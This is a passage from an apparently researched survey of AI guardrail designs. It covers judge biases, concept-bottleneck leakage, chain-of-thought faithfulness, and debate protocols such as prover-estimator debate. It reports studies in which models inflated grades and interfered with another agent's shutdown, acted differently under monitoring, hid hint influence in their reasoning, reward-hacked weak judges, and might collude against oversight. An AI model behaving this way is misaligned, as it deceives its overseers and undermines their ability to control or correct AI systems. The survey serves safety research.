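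The system's answers depend on the proposer even though the system runs the code. In another experiment, people saw numbers from an unknown category and guessed which others belonged to it. Those who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30", even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. Those who saw 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the same result in any order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But the system reproduced the human pattern, because it holds at most 70 rules at a time and the language model suggests new ones based on those it already has. This makes the system a good model of people, but in a guardrail it would mean that early records could prevent the right theory from ever being proposed.

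In the double format, the English and the Python can also disagree. The prior depends on the English and the likelihood on the Python, and the formula for the posterior doesn't require the two to match. For example, the description "multiples of three" could come with code that also accepts 31. The theory would then have the prior of a simple rule and the fit of a more complicated one. A reader who saw only the English would not know about the exception.

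The researchers built a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to find out which product they want. A short Python program can't decide whether a brand of shampoo fits a customer's answer, so a language model estimated the likelihood. The rest of the Bayesian calculation was exact because the list of products was finite. The assistant chose more informative questions than language models that worked without the Bayesian calculation, and it found the preferred product more often. A model's estimates can therefore be useful, but the task couldn't show whether they leaned towards some products.

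A language model could also judge the prior, but its judgments of plausibility may again differ from the intended ones. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tests whether models prefer simple explanations. The models receive an incomplete set of facts and some observations, and must supply the missing facts or rules that would explain the observations. Techniques that make models reason longer improved the results only moderately.

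### What language models prefer as judges

Most of what researchers know about the biases of language-model judges comes from a different task, grading other models' answers. Some of these biases do not depend on who wrote the answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed a judge's verdict, and others in which judges favoured longer texts.

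Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs, could matter more when one network both proposes and scores theories. It is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer for being better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other answers to it, whoever wrote them. The paper therefore compares each judge's votes for itself with its votes in similar cases where self-preference is impossible. In this comparison, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference measured.

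Detailed marking schemes don't remove language models' bias towards their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that checked answers against lists of criteria, and measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating bias. One suspected cause was familiarity, since a model's own text contains few words that the model rates as improbable. But among the most familiar texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical ones. Recognition made a clearer difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for programming answers that a judge correctly identified as its own.

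Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten language models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then judge the choices. The choices differed between models but contained no text the models had written. When the judges didn't know who had made a choice, self-preference disappeared, and after corrections for quality and strictness, a small bias against their own choices remained. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of choices labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

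Under the test of Orseau and colleagues, none of this needs to be explained by a goal, because a rule such as "add points to whatever carries my name" is enough. Engineers can also reduce it, for example by hiding the names or judging each pair in both orders.

Self-preference may be harmless in a theory-based predictor if one model writes all the theories and overrates them equally, because the bias cancels out when the theories are compared. It becomes a problem when theories come from several sources. For example, Bengio and colleagues want to add human scientists' theories to the network's own, and a scorer with a self-preference would undervalue the human ones.

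### Models that protect other models

Experiments in which a score has consequences give more direct evidence about goals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading language models. In some tasks, a model graded another AI agent's work, which deserved a low grade, with information that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the research, confirmed to Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompts did not mention protecting the agent. The model only saw records of how well the two had worked together. All eight models sometimes gave misleading grades or protected the agent in other ways, including interfering with the shutdown and behaving differently when they expected monitoring. They did this more often when past cooperation had been better, with rates reaching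 99% in some cases.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments with five of the models. In most scenarios, protection again increased with better past cooperation, but the rates were less stable. Two models came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while one, Gemini 3 Flash, differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when they reran that model with their set-up unchanged. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI agent had, so loyalty among AI systems probably doesn't explain the protection.

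Researchers have suggested other causes. According to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, the original team suspects that models either absorb ideas about loyalty and survival from human writing or, because they are trained not to cause harm, treat deleting an AI as harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, similarly suggest that models may imitate human drives. The replication did not identify a cause.

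The results come closer to hidden agency than self-preference does, because the false grades and the interference with the shutdown have little in common except the outcome they promote. "Prevents the shutdown" describes them more briefly than any rule that treats them separately. In one model, Kimi K2.5, the written reasoning usually acknowledged the conflict with its instructions: 99% of the transcripts with misconduct both noted the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. (Another language model classified these transcripts, so the figure depends on a judge too.)

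The grades alone are weaker evidence, because a model that favors good colleagues would also inflate their grades, regardless of the consequences. Reversing the consequences, as with the two factories, would separate the two explanations. If a high grade led to the shutdown, a model that favors good colleagues would still give high grades, but one that inflates grades to prevent the shutdown would start giving low ones. In the grading scenarios that the replication describes, the low grade always leads to the shutdown.

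These models were also acting as agents, with tools to use and documents that explained the stakes. A scorer that sees only a theory and a record has far less information about what depends on its score. Hiding the consequences of a score is therefore a sensible precaution, like hiding authors' names from a judge. This is difficult for a guardrail, which has to predict the effects of an action. A question such as "Will this agent cause harm if it keeps running?" makes it fairly obvious what the answer will decide.

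## Readable intermediate steps that carry unlabelled information

A readable format lets people understand a written theory, but it doesn't ensure that the network that writes the theory, or the language model that answers questions from it, uses its words as people do. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classifiers that must describe a picture in predefined terms before classifying it.

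### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into two networks. A concept network takes an image and scores each item on a list of named concepts. An answer network predicts the answer from those scores alone. In a theory-based predictor, the list would be the theory, the concept network would be the proposer, and the answer network would be the answerer.

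One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. If a radiologist notices that the concept network has scored a flaw in the image as a bone spur, she can correct that score and get a new grade.

The researchers compared three ways of training the two networks:

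1. In independent training, the concept network learns to predict the concepts that people have labelled, and the answer network learns to predict the answer from those labels. The networks meet only afterwards.
2. In sequential training, the concept network learns in the same way, but the answer network then learns from its scores instead of the human labels.
3. In joint training, both networks learn at once, and training minimises the error in the answers plus λ times the error in the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts count.

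On the birds, the jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9% of photos, the sequentially trained model in 24.3% and the independently trained model in 24.0%. An ordinary network without named concepts got 17.5% wrong. On the x-rays, all three models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

### How concept scores leak

Joint training did better on the birds partly because the scores can carry more information than their labels suggest, which researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains it with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the concepts should be useless. Leakage could develop as follows, using illustrative numbers.

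1. At first the concept network gives fur and tail a score of 0.98 in every photo. The answer network can only guess, at a loss of 0.69 nats per photo.
2. Training lowers the score for tail to 0.96 when the animal is a cat, and the score for fur to 0.96 when it is a dog. This adds only 0.02 nats to the concept loss, because both scores are still nearly right.
3. The answer network learns to compare the two scores. If fur has the higher one, the animal is a cat. The loss on the answers falls almost to zero.

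Joint training favours this arrangement unless λ is above about 34, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 in their bird experiments. Anyone who reads the scores as yes or no will see "fur, tail" for every animal and won't know how the classifier tells them apart.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found this effect in the x-ray task by training models with only one concept each. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. For the least informative concept, predicting from the true value gave an average error of 0.80 grades, while a jointly trained model restricted to that concept had an error of 0.44. That is almost as good as the 0.42 from joint training with all ten concepts, so the model's score for that one concept evidently carried much more information than the concept's label.

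Sequential and independent training gave errors of 0.75 and 0.79 for that concept, close to the 0.80 obtained using its true value. Separate training removes one channel for leakage because the concept network is trained only to match the human labels and receives no signal from the answer. Adjusting its score for fur to carry information about the answer would therefore not improve its training result. But sequential training still gave slightly lower errors than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that some leakage remained.

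### What separate training leaves open

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage under sequential training with an extreme example. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct label for both concepts was always no. Half the remaining digits were odd, so a model that used only these labels would be right 50% of the time. The answer network was right 69% of the time.

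The concept network had never trained to distinguish odd from even numbers. Its scores were still informative because they depend on how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5. A handwritten 9, for instance, looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The scores therefore preserve some of the structure of the original images, which the answer network learned to use. An accuracy of 69% requires at least 0.11 bits of information per image, whereas the true labels contain none.

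Even meaningless concepts can carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues randomly split images of four digits into two groups, in up to 100 different ways, and trained a concept network to predict which group each image was in for each split. An answer network given the concept network's scores classified digits as odd or even with 92.4% accuracy. Its accuracy was 78.3% when it was given the correct yes-or-no labels instead, and a network given the images themselves reached 99%.

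Independent training closes this channel during training, because the answer network learns only from human labels and so can't learn to use information in the scores' decimals. After training, though, it receives scores unlike its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the method's tendency to perform worse to this mismatch, and recommends sequential training as a compromise. In a guardrail, sequential training would reopen the channel that Mahinpei and colleagues found.

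### Yes-or-no concepts

Concepts that are strictly yes or no leave no decimals to read. Havasi and colleagues call these hard concepts, and the usual scores soft. Their hard models train both networks independently and then average over possible lists of concepts:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(y | c)

Here x is the image, y is the answer, and c is one complete list of yes-or-no concepts. The estimate of the sum uses 200 lists drawn from the concept network. The formula has the same form as the averaged prediction of a theory-based predictor, with lists in place of theories.

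These are some of their results for the birds. A photo counts as correct in the middle column only if all 112 attributes are right.

| Concepts and training | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, allowing for correlations | 81.4% | 81.7% |

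The clearest sign of leakage comes from the joint model with λ = 0.01, which almost never got all of a bird's attributes right but usually named the species. Koh and colleagues had measured an average error of only about 3% per attribute with the same λ, but if errors at that rate were independent, all 112 attributes would be correct only about 3% of the time.

Havasi and colleagues also attribute the lower concept accuracy of soft models in general to leakage. This is doubtful, because the independently trained soft model scored only 48.1% even though its concept network was trained without species labels. The hard models were trained for 150 rounds and the soft ones for 60, which may explain part of the gap.

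The last row shows one of the two repairs the researchers propose. An ordinary concept network predicts each concept separately, so it may give some probability to an animal with both fur and scales. The repaired network predicts the concepts in order, taking the earlier ones into account. This brought the hard model within one percentage point of the best joint model, but training took about five times as much computing time. On a second task, scoring how ill hospital patients were, the repaired hard model did slightly better than every soft model.

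Their other repair is for lists that lack an important concept. It adds a side channel, which users can switch off, containing unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself. In tests with incomplete lists, the side channel recovered the accuracy that hard models otherwise lost. The unlabelled information remained, but in a known place, and the researchers could estimate how much the answers depended on it.

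Replacing the scores with the true concepts is a simple test for leakage. If the answer network uses the concepts as labelled, its answers should improve. The independent and hard models' answers did improve, but the sequential and joint soft models soon got worse and still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

Rounding each concept to yes or no would not be enough without independent training. A list of 112 yes-or-no concepts can carry up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight. A jointly trained network could therefore encode the species in a few wrong attributes. A hard format also doesn't restrict the probabilities P(c | x), which still come from an unrestricted network. A bias in them would shift the average, as it did for the pumps.

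### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. It defines leakage using mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A concept's score leaks information about the task if it reveals more about the answer than the concept's true label does. Because scores are continuous, researchers can only estimate this excess, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) is one of several recent attempts.

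He mainly argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled scales, for example, a classifier without leakage can't recognise reptiles reliably, and its concepts still won't fully explain the answers. He would allow leakage but also train the model to answer well when a user supplies all the true concepts. He reports that such models remain accurate and respond properly to corrections.

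This is a reasonable trade-off for a radiologist who wants accurate grades and a way to correct them. But a guardrail's users need to know what else influenced an estimate of harm, and a model can respond properly to corrections while unlabelled information still affects its uncorrected answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage raises legitimate safety concerns, such as reliance on accidental correlations, but regards them as general problems of neural networks and doesn't try to refute them.

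### Whether written reasoning states what drove the answer

Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In the usual test, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

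*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of the best-known study of this kind, published in 2025 by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning rewarded the use of hints, models used them more often but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

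Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%), but larger models did not consistently do so more often than smaller ones. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was about their own supposed earlier answer.

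These figures depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge was a language model, which assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For hints about the professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% according to the judge and 97.3% according to the second procedure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study, 74.8% in Young's and 59% in an earlier test in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The tests used different hints and criteria, so the scores can't show whether models are improving. Chua and Evans's comparison is more informative because it uses a single test, in which a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning described the influence of a cue only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for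 R1.

Some switched answers may also be accidents, since a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes pick the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats such contradictions as evidence that the arguments didn't produce the answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of a prompt to see which ones affect a model's choice. It found cases where the reasoning made no false claim but left out important parts of the decision.

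In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to a source document even if their training inclined them against its content. The paper reports that in 65.1% of cases a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time. All three models are well behind the current generation. The Claude result is a problem for anyone monitoring the reasoning, because the argument looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the task was to follow the source.

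*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The multiple-choice questions in the hint tests are often easy enough to answer without reasoning.

### Bypasses and double meanings

A language model has access to the question while it writes its answer, so information can reach the answer without passing through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes to measure how much information bypasses the reasoning in this way. One of its conditions, completeness, is that the question adds little information about the answer once the reasoning is known. The researchers test this by blocking the model's access to the question or to the reasoning and comparing the resulting answers.

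A theory-based predictor could prevent such a bypass by giving its answerer only the theory and the new question. However, the concept models in the leakage experiments had no bypass either. The answer network received information about an image only through the named concepts, which still carried information that their names did not describe. A complete chain of reasoning can also carry information that its words do not describe.

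The problem disappears if fixed code interprets the theory. Young describes Faithful CoT, which translates a question into a program and runs it, so the program itself produces the answer. But it works only for questions that someone can translate into code.

### Leakage without a goal

None of these experiments shows hidden agency. Leakage under joint training follows from the loss, which rewards any score that helps the answer network. In the experiment with 4s and 5s, the concept network was not trained on the task that its scores helped with. These networks are devices by the test of Orseau and colleagues, and so is a model that follows a professor's opinion without mentioning it.

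The experiments show something more limited. Networks can use a format's labels differently from people, and ordinary training is enough to bring this about.

### Whether reuse anchors the meaning of words

One reply is that reusing the same words in many contexts anchors their meaning, an argument also made in the case for Scientist AI. For example, the word "load" occurs in theories about pumps, bridges and power grids. If a network gave the word a private meaning that helped with pumps, its answers about bridges would get worse, and training would correct this.

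The bird experiments are evidence against a simple version of this reply. Each attribute had to be present in at least 10% of the photos, so a label such as "black wings" applied to many species, and joint training still produced leakage. But those labels were unusually easy to predict without detecting the attributes, because every bird of a species had the same labels. A network could recognise the species first and then list its attributes without using the wings in the photo. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) distinguishes such labels from those that can differ between two examples of the same class. The x-ray labels were of the second, more demanding kind, and joint training produced leakage there too.

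But in each of these experiments the concepts served only one task. A fairer test of the reply would train concept networks for one, ten and a hundred different tasks that share the same concepts, and measure the leakage on each task. If leakage fell steadily as tasks were added, that would support the reply. Leakage could also rise, because joint training on more tasks gives the scores more answers to encode. Replacing the scores with true concepts would show whether the answer networks had learned to use the labels as people do.

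A network can tell from the surrounding text whether a question is about pumps or bridges, so it could use a private meaning that matters only in a few contexts. An average over many tasks could hide that meaning, so the test has to include the questions on which safety depends. For written theories, an engineer could reword theory B without changing its meaning and check whether the estimated risk of overheating stays at 0.40.

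## Debate between a network that argues and one that estimates

Another way to restrain a proposer is to train an opponent, a second network rewarded for exposing the proposer's mistakes. The proposer can still write anything. Most research on this idea concerns false claims, but an opponent could also point out theories the proposer leaves out.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, in which case his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about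 one in a million.

This protects the verifier against any prover, whatever its abilities or aims. A proof kernel gives the same protection but has to read the whole proof, while this verifier asks only a few random questions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recall a theorem that a fast verifier can, by such questioning, check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE.

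### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) kept the weak judge but replaced the random questions with an opponent. Two networks each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which network gave more true and useful information, and training rewards each network for winning. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

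One example is counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If a network claims 173, its opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The correct counts are 97 and 75, but the network's must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

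Irving and colleagues prove that debate can also settle every question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the half with the mistake. In a small experiment, they used a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Obfuscated arguments

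Real debaters may be unable to find the wrong step in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. It found that a dishonest debater could often split a false claim into many steps so that neither side knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. A debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters can tell that one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which.

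Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly makes claims that sound reasonable and support the false answer, but each has only about a 50% chance of being true. After many such steps, the debater has enough false claims to defend almost anything. The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. The researchers concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

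The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument. This gives up the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which is that it examines only a tiny part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two networks. The prover splits claims into parts and chooses which part to pursue. The estimator only assigns probabilities, so an honest estimator can express doubt about an argument without having to locate the mistake.

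1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The system draws yes or no with that probability. The prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the question into subclaims, with a fixed rule for deriving the answer from them.
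3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The system draws a truth value for each and applies the rule, which gives 1 for yes or 0 for no. If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim as the next question, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
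5. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim directly, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. On average, the prover profits in step 3 only if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its old one in the direction the prover predicted. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that an estimator can't gain by giving false probabilities early on.

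Suppose a pressure test shows that one of a plant's ten valves leaks, but not which one. The question is whether any valve leaks. With one split and ρ = 2, the starting reward is ¼, the reward for the split has a weight of ½ and the last reward has a weight of 1. (The figures are illustrative.)

A truthful prover answers yes and offers two subclaims, "the pressure fell" and "the gauge was working". An honest estimator gives both subclaims a probability of 1, and the prover earns 0.25. If the estimator instead gives the answer a probability of 0.5, the prover's expected starting reward drops to 0.125. But the estimator must then either contradict itself or lower the probabilities of the subclaims too, say to 0.75 each. The prover picks one subclaim and says "too low", the judge confirms that the subclaim is true, and the prover earns another 0.25.

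A prover that falsely answers no when asked whether any of ten valves leaks might split its answer into ten subclaims, each stating that a particular valve is sound. In an ordinary debate, an opponent who had to guess which valve leaks would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and specify that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a valve and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so its average gain is zero.

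| Prover's answer | Estimator's behaviour | Start | Split | Judge | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (true) | honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes (true) | starts at 0.5 and stays consistent | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Yes (true) | starts at 0.5, then honest | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| No (false) | doubts all ten valves equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prover that could identify the sound valves would gain 0.1 every time. The theorem behind the protocol therefore compares the prover with an estimator that can use the prover's network and do some further computation.

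### The theorem and its stability condition

For a debate with d splits, the theorem has two parts. A truthful prover that can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average reward to about

P(prover is right) / ρ^(d+1)

A prover facing such an estimator can therefore earn the full amount only by answering correctly.

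The guarantee for truthful provers requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε. An argument that needs two subclaims to both hold has ρ = 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of claiming that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

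An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. An estimator could give the conclusion a probability of only 0.5 while giving each step 0.995. With the rewards from the valve example, it would gain 0.125 at the start and lose only 0.005 before the judge. Setting ρ to 100 removes this incentive but also cuts the starting reward to 1/10,000. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d.

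The protocol may reject a true argument that is unstable. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the limit on the reward for false answers doesn't depend on stability. But that limit is an average over questions, and it assumes that the human judgements at the last level are correct. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and the proof constructs one using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so each split has to be small. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

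### A rival that names omitted theories

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues, and hope that future work can combine the two. In one possible combination, after the system has calculated an answer, a rival proposer could add a theory that the original proposer omitted. The system would score the new theory and recalculate, and the rival's reward would be the size of the change in the answer, minus a small penalty. The original proposer would lose what the rival gains, so it would do better to include important theories from the start.

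In the pump example, a proposer that omits theory B produces a risk estimate of 0.02. A rival that names B raises the estimate to 0.21 and earns the difference, 0.19, minus the fee. A fee of 0.01 would discourage the rival from proposing far-fetched theories. For example, a theory that predicts overheating with certainty but has a thousandth of theory A's weight would move the estimate by only 0.001. The rival has to find the missing theory, but the judge only has to score it, which is usually much easier.

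This works only if the judge scores new theories correctly. If its scores were tilted 3 nats towards theory A, adding B would raise the estimate only to 0.038, and the guardrail would still release the action. The judge also has to detect duplicates. If the rival submitted theory B in ten different wordings and the judge counted each in full, the estimate would rise to about 0.37.

The two proposers must not collude either. If both had learned to favour releasing the action, the rival could stay silent about theory B and give up its reward. They wouldn't need to communicate, since two copies of one network would have the same preference. They may also share a blind spot, for example if theories about load were rare in their training data. Using proposers from different developers, or human experts as rivals, would reduce both risks.

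Even an independent rival leaves the proposer some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the 2023 protocol, in which the verifier accepts any probability close enough to the correct one. A debater can shift its probabilities within this margin and still win. The shifts can carry information about something unrelated to the debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a proposer could omit theories that would each move an answer by less than the fee, choosing the omissions to bias every answer in the same direction. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which requires more work from the verifier.

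### Experiments with opponents

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long texts. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover's reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

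The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve. But the networks may have been too small for the task, and the researchers list model size among their limitations. They also trained the estimator to match another language model's verdicts instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the protocol itself, though it shows that an equilibrium that is good in theory needn't be easy to reach. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly argues that research on supervising stronger systems should focus on what debate can teach a network, as well as on which answers debate can certify.

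A simpler form of opposition has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the network soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

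The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and others improved accuracy but made reward hacking worse, with critics winning through spurious objections. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used one model in both roles, which is convenient but would make collusion easier if the model had a hidden goal.

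*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming tasks and logic puzzles, without training them further. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge did less checking when it was given a critique. A judge of rival theories would likewise have to test each theory against the data rather than rely on the rival's description of it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single objection may be enough.

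### Whether debate trains networks to pursue goals

Debate rewards a network for its effect on a judge, which could teach it to pursue goals. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) told its debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective" and forbade them to concede. A network trained to win might learn to manipulate people. The critics that exploited the judge's preference for long texts show how this can begin.

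Irving and colleagues reply that debaters in their design can choose what to argue, and may even agree, so no one has to defend a falsehood. An opponent can also win by exposing a misleading statement. They therefore hope that the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, but acknowledge that people may believe what they want to hear. Evidence on whether sincerity helps is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that it does, but also that models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments against their own beliefs.

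Prover-estimator debate leaves less room for persuasion because the judge sees one small claim at the end and the estimator submits probabilities instead of arguments. The theorem also covers a prover with goals, since it assumes the prover may be an adversary. However, a prover that gives a false answer to one question in a million loses almost none of its average reward, even if safety depends on that question.

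A rival proposer has nobody to persuade if the theories are programs and fixed code scores them. Persuasive wording then can't increase the rival's reward, and its goal of changing the answer is useful. If a language model scores the theories instead, the rival will be rewarded for any wording that the model overrates.

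## Scientist AI: a free generator and a neutral estimator

In Scientist AI, an unrestricted network proposes theories. The system has no opponent to expose that network's mistakes, so it relies on a second network, the estimator, to judge every proposal. The effects of the estimator's judgements should not influence what it judges to be true. LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system, holds that only the estimator has to be neutral.

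### How the design changed

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues divided Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. They wanted to use it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help build more powerful AI safely.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) shifted the emphasis to single statements in ordinary language. Each statement is a claim about the world that is either true or false. A network that has learned the language can estimate the probability of statements that never occurred in its training data.

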